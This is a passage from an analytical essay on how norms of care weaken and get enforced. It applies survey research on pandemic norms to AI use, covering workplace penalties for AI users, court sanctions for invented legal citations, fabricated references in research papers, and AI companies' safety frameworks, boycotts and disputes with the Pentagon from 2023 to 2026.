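Andrighetto and colleagues still consider the theory of tightness plausible and offer several explanations. Cultures may need more than a few months to tighten. Each threat may strengthen only the norms that help against it, so that a society becomes tight overall by surviving many different threats. Or an invisible danger such as a virus may cause panic and selfish behaviour, such as hoarding, that a visible one would not. Gelfand (2021) argues that groups tighten in response to signals of threat and can misjudge the danger when those signals are distorted. Gelfand's examples are that people resisted tightening during the pandemic although the danger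 was real, and that exaggerated threats cause unnecessary tightening in populist movements.

The second explanation fits the results best, since handwashing was the only norm that clearly changed. It would imply that an AI accident tightens norms on the kind of failure that caused it and little else. If criminals used a new model for a major cyberattack, companies might come under pressure to test for cyberattacks while their other tests stayed the same. Many dangers from AI are also as hard to see as a virus, so people could easily underestimate or exaggerate them.

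### Whether a weakened norm recovers

The 43-country study compared only two points in time. In *Risk, sanctions and norm change*, Vriens, Andrighetto and Tummolini (2024) followed one norm as danger fell and then rose. Between June 2021 and February 2022 they surveyed 1,977 people in Rome, in ten waves, each with new respondents, about how far apart people stand in a supermarket queue. The official minimum was 1 metre throughout. Weekly COVID-19 deaths in the region fell from 74 to 7 over the summer, then rose to 123.

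In June, respondents thought others kept 103 centimetres apart on average. By August the figure was 95. It reached its lowest point, 92, in November, when deaths had been rising for weeks, and never returned to 100. Expected enforcement fell further. Respondents thought people would object to anyone closer than 91 centimetres in June, and to anyone closer than about 80 in August. That distance recovered to 85 in January, then dropped back to 80 in February, when deaths were at their highest.

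Respondents' beliefs about what others thought people *should* do barely changed, staying between 104 and 112 centimetres. The standard survived even as people came to expect less compliance and less enforcement, so the norm weakened but did not reverse. Vriens and colleagues had considered two possibilities, that norms would rise and fall with the danger or that they would erode permanently. The results lie in between, since expectations responded when the danger returned, but late and incompletely. This may be because people react more strongly to a few violations than to many acts of compliance, which makes expectations easier to lower than to raise.

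In the last two waves, respondents also said whether they would ask someone who stood too close to step back, and whether they would change their answer if they knew more about other people in Rome:

| Respondents imagine that most people in Rome ... | Change in willingness to object, percentage points |
|---|---|
| would object themselves | +5 |
| approve of objecting | +7 |
| keep their distance | −18 |
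| think that one should keep one's distance | −13 |

Many who would stop objecting said that a rare breach was tolerable when most people followed the rule. Others feared an aggressive reaction and preferred to leave the objection to somebody else. The first reason is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found in *Conditional punishment*, where people punished more when most others followed the norm. The Roman answers were hypothetical, but the fear of retaliation was probably realistic.

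Critics of AI companies often try to shame a developer that didn't test its models by pointing out that most others do. The results from Rome suggest that this could make some people less inclined to object, because the problem seems small. Showing that the public supports those who speak up might strengthen enforcement more.

### The worked example in reverse

In the earlier example, 20% of an office prevailed because they punished half of the unchecked work they saw. Suppose they now punish only 10% of it, perhaps because they fear retaliation, feel less at risk or expect to change jobs. The rest of the office still punishes careful work 5% of the time. The chance of punishment is then:

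- for lax conduct, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- for careful conduct, 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

The pressure now favours laxness, although nobody's preferences have changed and the strict colleagues still punish twice as often as everyone else. At these rates, a third of the office would have to prefer care for the risk of being punished for laxness to equal the risk of being punished for care (0.05 / 0.15).

How quickly conduct changes depends on how people respond to punishment. If each punishment makes the target switch conduct, the careful share of the office falls from 71% towards 33%, getting halfway there in about 11 rounds. If the strict colleagues then return to punishing half of the unchecked work, the careful share regains half of what it lost in about five rounds. In this example, a norm can recover faster than it decays, but only once people resume enforcing it. In Rome, people were slow to expect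 one another to resume enforcement.

If punishment also changes what people prefer, care still spreads, but it takes more than 50 rounds instead of six to grow from 20% to 78%.

A crisis could also make the majority punish careful work more often. If they punish it more than 12.5% of the time while the strict colleagues still punish half of the unchecked work, the net pressure favours laxness. But if a crisis doubled both groups' punishment rates, the net pressure towards care would also double, from 0.06 to 0.12.

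The effect of a threat therefore depends largely on what people think causes the danger. If they blame carelessness, the threat should make the strict minority punish more. If they blame delay, it should make the majority punish caution more, and AI companies' retreats from safety pledges may be an example. We cannot tell from the models of tightness which will happen, because neither carelessness nor delay causes the threat in them.

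### Conditions under which norms weaken

In this table, "modelled" means the effect occurs in a simulation or in the arithmetic above, "observed" means researchers measured it in people, and "conjectured" means it rests on historical interpretation or inference.

| Condition | Status | Basis and main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Strict people object less often while others punish strictness as before | Modelled | The worked example; no reversal if punishment changes preferences |
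| Ties are weak and people often move | Modelled | Third-party punishers die out; moderate mobility helps them if they can use it to escape |
| Cooperation becomes more expensive relative to its benefit | Modelled | Simulations by Zimmaro and colleagues, which contain no punishment |
| Danger subsides, and enforcement lags when it returns | Observed | Distancing in Rome, where the standard itself survived |
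| People think most others comply, so objecting seems unnecessary | Observed | Stated intentions in Rome; an earlier experiment found the opposite |
| People see signs that others have broken the rules | Observed | Graffiti and litter; apparently only when little is at stake |
| People fear for their security and no authority can punish offenders | Conjectured | Elias's account of decivilising processes |
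| People see caution, not carelessness, as the danger | Conjectured | Follows from the worked example if the majority reacts strongly enough |
| The conduct becomes common and seems harmless | Conjectured | A correlation across 150 norms, which could run the other way |
| The danger is too abstract for people to notice | Conjectured | One of several explanations for the results of the pandemic survey |

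## Penalties for careless AI use at work, in court and in research

People already face penalties for using AI in ways that others disapprove of. Unlike the research on handwashing or queues, these cases involve AI itself. Colleagues often think less of people who use AI at all, whereas courts fine or suspend lawyers for failing to check its output, for example when they file citations that a chatbot invented.

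### How people judge colleagues who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with more than 4,400 people, also described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In the first, 497 participants imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using the AI tool expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone how they had done the task.

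Their fears were realistic. In the second experiment, 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. The participants rated the employees who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

In the third experiment, 1,718 participants acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did. They were told that their own pay depended on how well the candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either. Managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user, perhaps because they expected better work. This is a problem for a minority that keeps to a strict norm, because abstaining can also lose someone a job. In the emoji experiment, by contrast, participants did not single out people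 who had declined to use a language model. If more managers take up AI, they may start to penalize candidates who abstain from it instead of those who use it.

The penalty also depends on the task. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 participants, it disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. All four experiments recruited participants online and involved strangers, so the penalty may be smaller among colleagues who know each other's work.

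Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, studied 1,026 engineers who reviewed identical code. Reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Since the code was the same, the reviewers can't have been reacting to careless work.

This penalty may fade as AI use spreads. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found no penalty for disclosed AI use among code reviewers who were used to AI, and its results were precise enough to rule out one as large as Acar and colleagues had found. Even in the earlier experiment, reviewers who had adopted AI imposed practically no penalty (a standardised difference of −0.02), but only 41% had adopted it. If the same people become more tolerant as they take up AI, the norm against using it is reversing in software development,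 while the norm that code should work is unaffected. However, this evidence compares different people rather than following the same people as they take up AI. The newer study's disclosure also presented the AI as a tool and left a named human responsible for the code.

Other settings may be slower to change. In research described in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people criticised using AI for social tasks much more than using it to write code or organise schedules, partly because it made the user seem to care less. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants rated advertisements for fictitious family doctors. If a doctor said they used AI, participants thought the doctor was less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment. The effect was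 stronger among younger participants, which is surprising if familiarity with AI removes the penalty.

### Why a penalty on all use drives it out of sight

Many people respond by hiding their AI use. The 19 computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) overwhelmingly reported hiding it from classmates and instructors, for example by dimming the screen when others were nearby. Eight described telling only certain people, such as close friends. Freelancers have a further reason for secrecy, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), because public reviews and platform scores affect whether they get more work. These are small interview studies, so they explain why people hide their AI use but don't measure how many workers do.

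Unclear rules make the problem worse. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) often reported that their department had no policy on language models, and one compared visible use to "a scarlet letter". Without a policy, people know that disclosing their use may harm them but cannot tell how much.

Because careful and careless users face the same penalty, some may stop using the chatbot and others may hide their use. Whether this makes work safer depends on how many stop and how much disclosing chatbot use helps others catch mistakes.

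Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in an office write 100 reports with a chatbot's help and 20 of these contain a made-up figure. Reviewers catch 80% of the faulty reports if they know about the chatbot and 30% if they don't. If everyone discloses their use, 4 faulty reports reach clients. Now suppose that colleagues begin to penalise any use, so 40 people give up the chatbot and the other 60 hide it. About 12 reports then contain a made-up figure, and about 8 of them reach clients, twice as many as before, even though AI use has fallen by 40%. In this example, use would have to fall by more than 71% before the penalty reduced the number of faulty reports reaching clients, even if people who write their own reports never make such mistakes.

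Hidden use also prevents people from learning from one another. An interviewee in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) had assumed that a colleague wrote high-level reports "from his head", without AI. A newcomer who believes this gets a false idea of what is normal in the office and can't see how an experienced user checks a chatbot's output. Reif and colleagues likewise suggest in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier poster on three of their experiments, that the penalty may make employees less willing to share good practice.

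### Invented citations in court

Court sanctions are the best-documented test of public penalties for careless AI use. The offence, citing cases that don't exist, is narrow and easy to verify. Judges publish their decisions with the offender's name, and lawyers have good reason to read them.

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. The judge also ordered them to write to their client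 and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

The case became famous, and the programmer Simon Willison predicted at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, Willison (2025) called his prediction naive.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the 1,492 US entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.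 Of the entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

Penalties vary widely, and judges often base them on what the lawyer did after the error was discovered. The cases below come from Vaquill and from two articles by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) and *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026).

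| US case | What the lawyer did after the error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Dec v. Mullin* | Admitted copying the citations from another brief, and apologised | A reprimand |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Was not forthcoming, in the court's view | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Corrected the brief without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | Filed more invented citations after a warning | $38,877.59 in fees and costs; the client lost the case by default |
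| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Deleted the invented cases but kept the claims about the law | $110,204.38, including fees |

The number of false citations also differed between cases, so candour does not explain all the variation in penalties. But the judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that more openness would probably, or might, have led to a lighter penalty, which gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes.

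Other institutions can add to a court's penalty. After the suspension in *Lnu*, the US immigration appeals board suspended one of the lawyers from its own proceedings for six months, in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026). In March 2026 a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned over a brief with fabricated quotations (National Law Review, *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours*). The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a lawyer indefinitely in November 2026 over four invented cases, but the lawyer had also neglected clients (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

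In *Dec v. Mullin*, the judges also criticised the opposing lawyers, though more mildly, for failing to notice and report the false citations. This comes close to a metanorm requiring people to report violations, which Strimling and Eriksson found to be rare in everyday life. Such a metanorm may be easier to establish in court, where the opposing side gains by exposing a mistake.

### Why cases rose, and why they may now be falling

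At first the sanctions seemed to have no effect. eDiscovery Today reported in *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) that the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number has fallen recently. Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would total about 200, although decisions that reach the database late will raise the figure.

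Greater use of AI probably explains much of the earlier rise. This explanation fits the large share of cases involving people without a lawyer, who can now produce a long legal argument in minutes. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) puts this share at 83% in Canada. It also cites the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, who observed that documents from such people had become better written but contained more fictitious references.

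Better detection may also have contributed. eDiscovery Today doubts this, arguing that if researchers had only become better at finding cases, they would also have found many more from 2023 and 2024. But the database contains only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. If judges in 2023 rarely checked whether citations existed, the errors they missed left no decisions for researchers to find. Only an audit of old filings could settle the question.

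Some of the evidence that penalties deter weakly comes from lawyers who reoffended. The National Law Review describes an Alabama bankruptcy case in which a lawyer whose motions contained fabricated quotations asked the court to reconsider its ruling, and the request contained more invented citations. The lawyer's firm eventually paid over $55,000 in the other side's fees. If criticism from the judge doesn't stop a lawyer, news of another lawyer's fine seems unlikely to. However, lawyers who learn from a warning don't appear in the database again, so it records only the failures of deterrence.

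A rough calculation suggests fines alone should deter little. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes a lawyer two hours that could otherwise be billed at $300 each. A $3,000 fine outweighs the lost $600 only if the chance of being fined is above one in five. In Vaquill's count, only 27% of the recorded US cases involving lawyers mention any sum, and many false citations presumably go unnoticed. Public embarrassment and the threat of suspension probably matter more to lawyers. People who represent themselves have no licence to lose and may never have heard of the earlier cases.

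Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the recent fall. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by *Nature*, which found that new models almost never cite academic sources that don't exist. The same improvement could reduce invented cases in court even if judges had never fined anyone. Canada is a partial exception. The same models are available there, but the count has kept growing, from 104 decisions in 2025 to 146 between January and late September 2026. Canadian courts also rarely punish severely, and about 77% of the decisions ended in a warning or no recorded sanction. These figures don't show that leniency caused the growth, since Canada's total could have grown for many other reasons, including more thorough searching.

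A drop in reported invented citations also doesn't necessarily mean that lawyers are being more careful. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) discusses a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief. False claims like these take longer to find than a case that doesn't exist. Judges who have seen many invented citations may also stop writing about them, so the drop may reflect weaker enforcement rather than better compliance.

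Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, or how many of their errors go unnoticed, which weakens all these explanations. If the number of AI-assisted filings had doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, the 19% fall in cases would mean a 59% fall in cases per filing. If it had fallen by 19%, the rate would not have changed. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker*, makes a similar point about comparing groups. In Lee's collection, 64% of entries concern people without a lawyer, but this doesn't show that they make errors more often than lawyers do.

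To isolate the effect of sanctions, researchers would need similar courts that faced the same AI models at the same time but punished differently. They could check random samples of filings from each, including filings that nobody had challenged. Differences between US courts offer some opportunities. Some require lawyers to label anything they produced with AI, while the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule but declined to adopt it. Labels could help readers decide what to check, but Joe Patrice, an editor at the website Above the Law, expects them to become useless. He argues in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that AI will soon be part of so much software that diligent lawyers would have to label everything.

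### False references in research

Researchers, like lawyers, cite sources that AI made up, but they rarely face any penalty. Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. They had retracted or corrected the other 1.6%, about 45 papers, but no retraction was over the fake citations and no correction fixed them, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*.

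The real number of false references is probably much higher. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates 146,932 in 2025 alone, across three preprint servers and the biomedical archive that Topaz used. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Yin's estimate is higher partly because it covers more fields, including some that adopted AI quickly.

Some publishers and preprint servers have begun to respond. arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for leaving unchecked AI output, such as invented references, in a manuscript. That is a severe penalty for a researcher in a fast-moving field, but it deters only authors who expect someone to check. Even NeurIPS, an AI conference whose reviewers know the technology well, accepted papers with fabricated citations in 2025. Undisclosed AI use is harder still to prove. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac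 has listed 1,054 suspected examples in the academic literature, some of them identifiable because authors had left in chatbot phrases such as "regenerate response". If a rule catches mainly authors who leave such phrases in, others will learn to delete them.

Courts have an advantage here because each side has a paid opponent who gains by finding its mistakes. A peer reviewer gains nothing by looking up forty references, and retracting a paper creates work and embarrassment for the journal. Topaz and colleagues recommend automatic reference checks before publication, which would remove most of this burden.

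False references kept increasing in journals, where penalties are rare, while invented citations have recently become less common in court. This difference may not show that sanctions work, because the biomedical data end in February 2026, before most of the decline in court cases, and papers typically take 100 to 200 days to appear. The next audit may show a similar fall in journals.

### Whether individuals should bear the blame

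Punishing individual users can distract from the companies that sell unreliable tools. The legal record names the lawyer but usually not the AI product, which is identified in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in Vaquill's count. Some of the named products were made for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research systems designed to look up real documents. Patrice complains that AI is being "forced" into almost all the software lawyers use. On this view, fining the lawyer gives the vendor little reason to improve the product.

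Judges say that a professional's duty does not depend on the tool. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a judge fined a senior lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, $2,500 in November 2026 for signing a brief with invented quotations. Goble reports in *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* that the judge called the duty to check "personal and nondelegable". The firm paid nothing because it had an AI policy, had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check AI output. In a Massachusetts case that Goble also describes, however, the judge ordered the lawyer's firm to pay the other side's fees.

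This reply explains why a lawyer can't blame the chatbot, but the chatbot's maker may still bear some responsibility. The maker is well placed to prevent thousands of false citations that whoever signs each brief would otherwise have to catch. If Charlotin is right about the recent decline, better tools have prevented more errors than fines have. The duty to check also doesn't justify looking down on colleagues for using AI at all, since careful users fulfil it.

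People may find it harder to stay careful as tools improve. If a chatbot invents one citation in five, a lawyer who checks five at random has a 67% chance of finding a false one. If it invents one in 200, the chance is about 2.5%, and the lawyer may conclude that checking is a waste of time. Any errors that remain are then more likely to reach the judge. People who represent themselves make up about 59% of the US entries. No professional body requires them to learn how to check citations, so they depend more than lawyers do on the tool's reliability.

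## What happened among AI developers, 2023 to 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had passed any regulation of the most advanced AI models by mid-2025. Any restraint the developers showed depended largely on their own promises and on pressure from staff, rivals, customers and campaigners. In 2026 the US government also pressed one developer to show less restraint.

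### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. California, New York and the European Union later drew on the frameworks for their AI laws.

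Governments seem to have done more than social sanctions to spread the practice of publishing safety reports. At a White House meeting in July 2023, several companies promised to publish them for their most powerful new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group, including Elon Musk's company xAI, promised to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments. A company that refused to sign would have stood out, so fear of disapproval may have helped, but there is no clear case of anyone punishing a company for not signing.

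A framework is also easy to adopt, because each company writes its own. The theory of asymmetric punishment should apply best to precautions like this, which inconvenience few people. Testing takes more work, and it spread less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, found that only three of the seven companies it graded reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. One of the others, Zhipu AI, had not yet published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

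### A rebuke from rivals

In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the report on safety tests that leading developers usually publish with a new model. An earlier version of Grok had just made headlines by praising Hitler. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible".

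Both critics worked for competitors, so the public had reason to discount their criticism. Barak seems to have anticipated this. In a post quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Barak wrote of having hesitated to comment on a competitor, but added that "it's not about competition". The hesitation suggests a metanorm against criticising rivals in public. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, since both had released models before publishing the reports on them. Such admissions make a critic more believable. The two researchers probably risked little by speaking out, because their own employers had no reason to object.

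xAI first responded with a protest. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it was false that xAI had not tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. In August 2025 xAI then published a model card for Grok 4 and a new version of its safety framework, which until then had been a draft. The rebuke may have brought this about. But the Future of Life Institute had recommended both steps in the same week as the rebuke, and xAI had already promised in Seoul to disclose its risk assessments.

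The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gives some idea of what happened after xAI released Grok 4. Outside experts grade each company in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). They finished the 2025 grades just before the release, and xAI ranked fourth of seven companies. A year later, in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), it ranked seventh of nine.

| Area | xAI, July 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
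|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | F |
| Information sharing | C+ | D |
| Overall | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |

xAI improved only in risk assessment, the area closest to the complaint about missing tests. This is what one would expect if the company supplied the missing document and otherwise carried on as before. The comparison is rough because the institute increased the number of indicators from 33 to 37 between the two editions, but it fits the earlier suspicion that a company can satisfy many of its critics by publishing a report.

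### The boycott of ChatGPT

Campaigners in their teens and twenties started QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI's ChatGPT, in late January 2026. Their original complaint was political. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting President Trump, and that US immigration authorities used a screening tool built on an OpenAI model. By mid-February about 17,000 people had signed up.

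The campaign grew much larger at the end of February because of a dispute over military AI. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The talks collapsed on 27 February, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting the public at risk for profit and urged users to switch to other chatbots, including Claude.

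*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), written for the analytics company Sensor Tower, estimates that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher on 28 February than on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States. Because daily uninstalls and one-star reviews are normally few, these percentages make the boycott look bigger than it was. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day fell only 2% from the week before, and ChatGPT's audience on phones remained 60 times as large as Claude's.

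QuitGPT soon claimed 2.5 million participants. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), that figure included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared a post about the boycott. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3% of them even if every participant had quit. The financial loss was probably small too. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts OpenAI's revenue target for the year at about $30 billion. If all 2.5 million participants had been paying $20 a month, their departure would have cost the company $600 million a year, or 2% of the target. Most users pay nothing, so the real loss was presumably a small fraction of that.

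OpenAI nevertheless changed the contract within days. The original text, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the company announced new wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new text also covers personal data that the government buys, such as location records from data brokers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the old text would have left this data available. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

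This is the clearest case in the record of a sanction changing what an AI company did. The change came within three days and addressed one of the critics' two main complaints. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a message to employees that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", which suggests that opinion inside the company mattered as well as the boycott. Lost subscriptions could not have done much damage in three days, so OpenAI was probably reacting to embarrassment, or to the prospect of worse damage later.

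The concession also apparently took nothing from the government that it wanted, since a Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, noted that Altman announced no change on the harder question of autonomous weapons. The contract bars the use of OpenAI's models to independently direct such weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI argues, however, that running its models solely in the cloud prevents their use in fully autonomous weapons. The Intercept (2026) thought that the company's explanations during the week had only raised further doubts. As in the trust game, a weak penalty seems to have worked only where complying meant giving up little.

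It did not stop ChatGPT from growing. In February OpenAI had more than 50 million paying consumers and 9 million paying business users, according to figures the Chinese technology site IT之家 collected in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). By December it had more than 100 million paying users in all and over 1.2 billion weekly users, as Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports.

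ChatGPT might have grown even faster without the boycott. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) links this to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses. OpenAI had also missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before the boycott began. Sales figures don't show whether customers left to punish OpenAI or moved to Claude because it writes better code.

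### When the government punished the stricter company

Anthropic was hurt much more by refusing the Pentagon's terms than OpenAI was by accepting them. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed the government to stop military contractors from using Claude.

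Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed. A judge in California temporarily blocked one designation in March, which reduced the risk that other customers would avoid Anthropic as "an industry pariah" (*WIRED*, quoted in Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*). In August the court ruled against the designation for good. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge, Rita Lin, found the government had imposed "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of the government's views. A week later, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk.

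On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law defines the risk more broadly. The majority also disagreed with the Californian judge about the facts. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

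In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has overturned several earlier rulings that favoured the government.

The difference between the two rulings may not matter much to other AI companies. The lesson for them is to keep quiet if the government punished Anthropic for what it said, or to accept the government's term if it punished Anthropic for refusing one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that the appeals court's reasoning could encourage the government to act more aggressively against other contractors it dislikes. In the worked example, a majority could block a stricter norm by punishing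 careful conduct more often, and a single, very powerful customer may have had the same effect here.

But the penalty also brought Anthropic to the attention of people who shared its views. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* describes chalk messages of support outside the company's offices. Radkani and colleagues found that observers who think a punisher is biased learn little about whether the punished act was wrong, and many of Claude's new users evidently saw the government as biased. Even OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation.

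How much Anthropic lost overall is unclear. It has told the courts that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but a company that is suing has an incentive to overestimate its losses. Its revenue still reached $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with about $10 billion a quarter at OpenAI, and in November it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. A smaller company with fewer other customers might not have survived the same treatment, so it would have had more reason to give in.

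Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon's classified systems, since OpenAI took its place within hours. The refusal may still have affected the terms. Anthropic had named surveillance and autonomous weapons as its limits, and critics judged OpenAI's contract by the same two. OpenAI said it shared them and had added a third, on automated high-stakes decisions.

### The retreat from pause pledges

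On 24 February 2026, three days before the break with the Pentagon, Anthropic itself weakened its best-known safety commitment by publishing a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without the pledge to pause.

Anthropic gave two main reasons, which Williams and Freund summarise. The first was that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Semafor reports that an executive made a similar argument to *TIME*, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The second reason was that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

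The pledge had always been conditional. A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. A later version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

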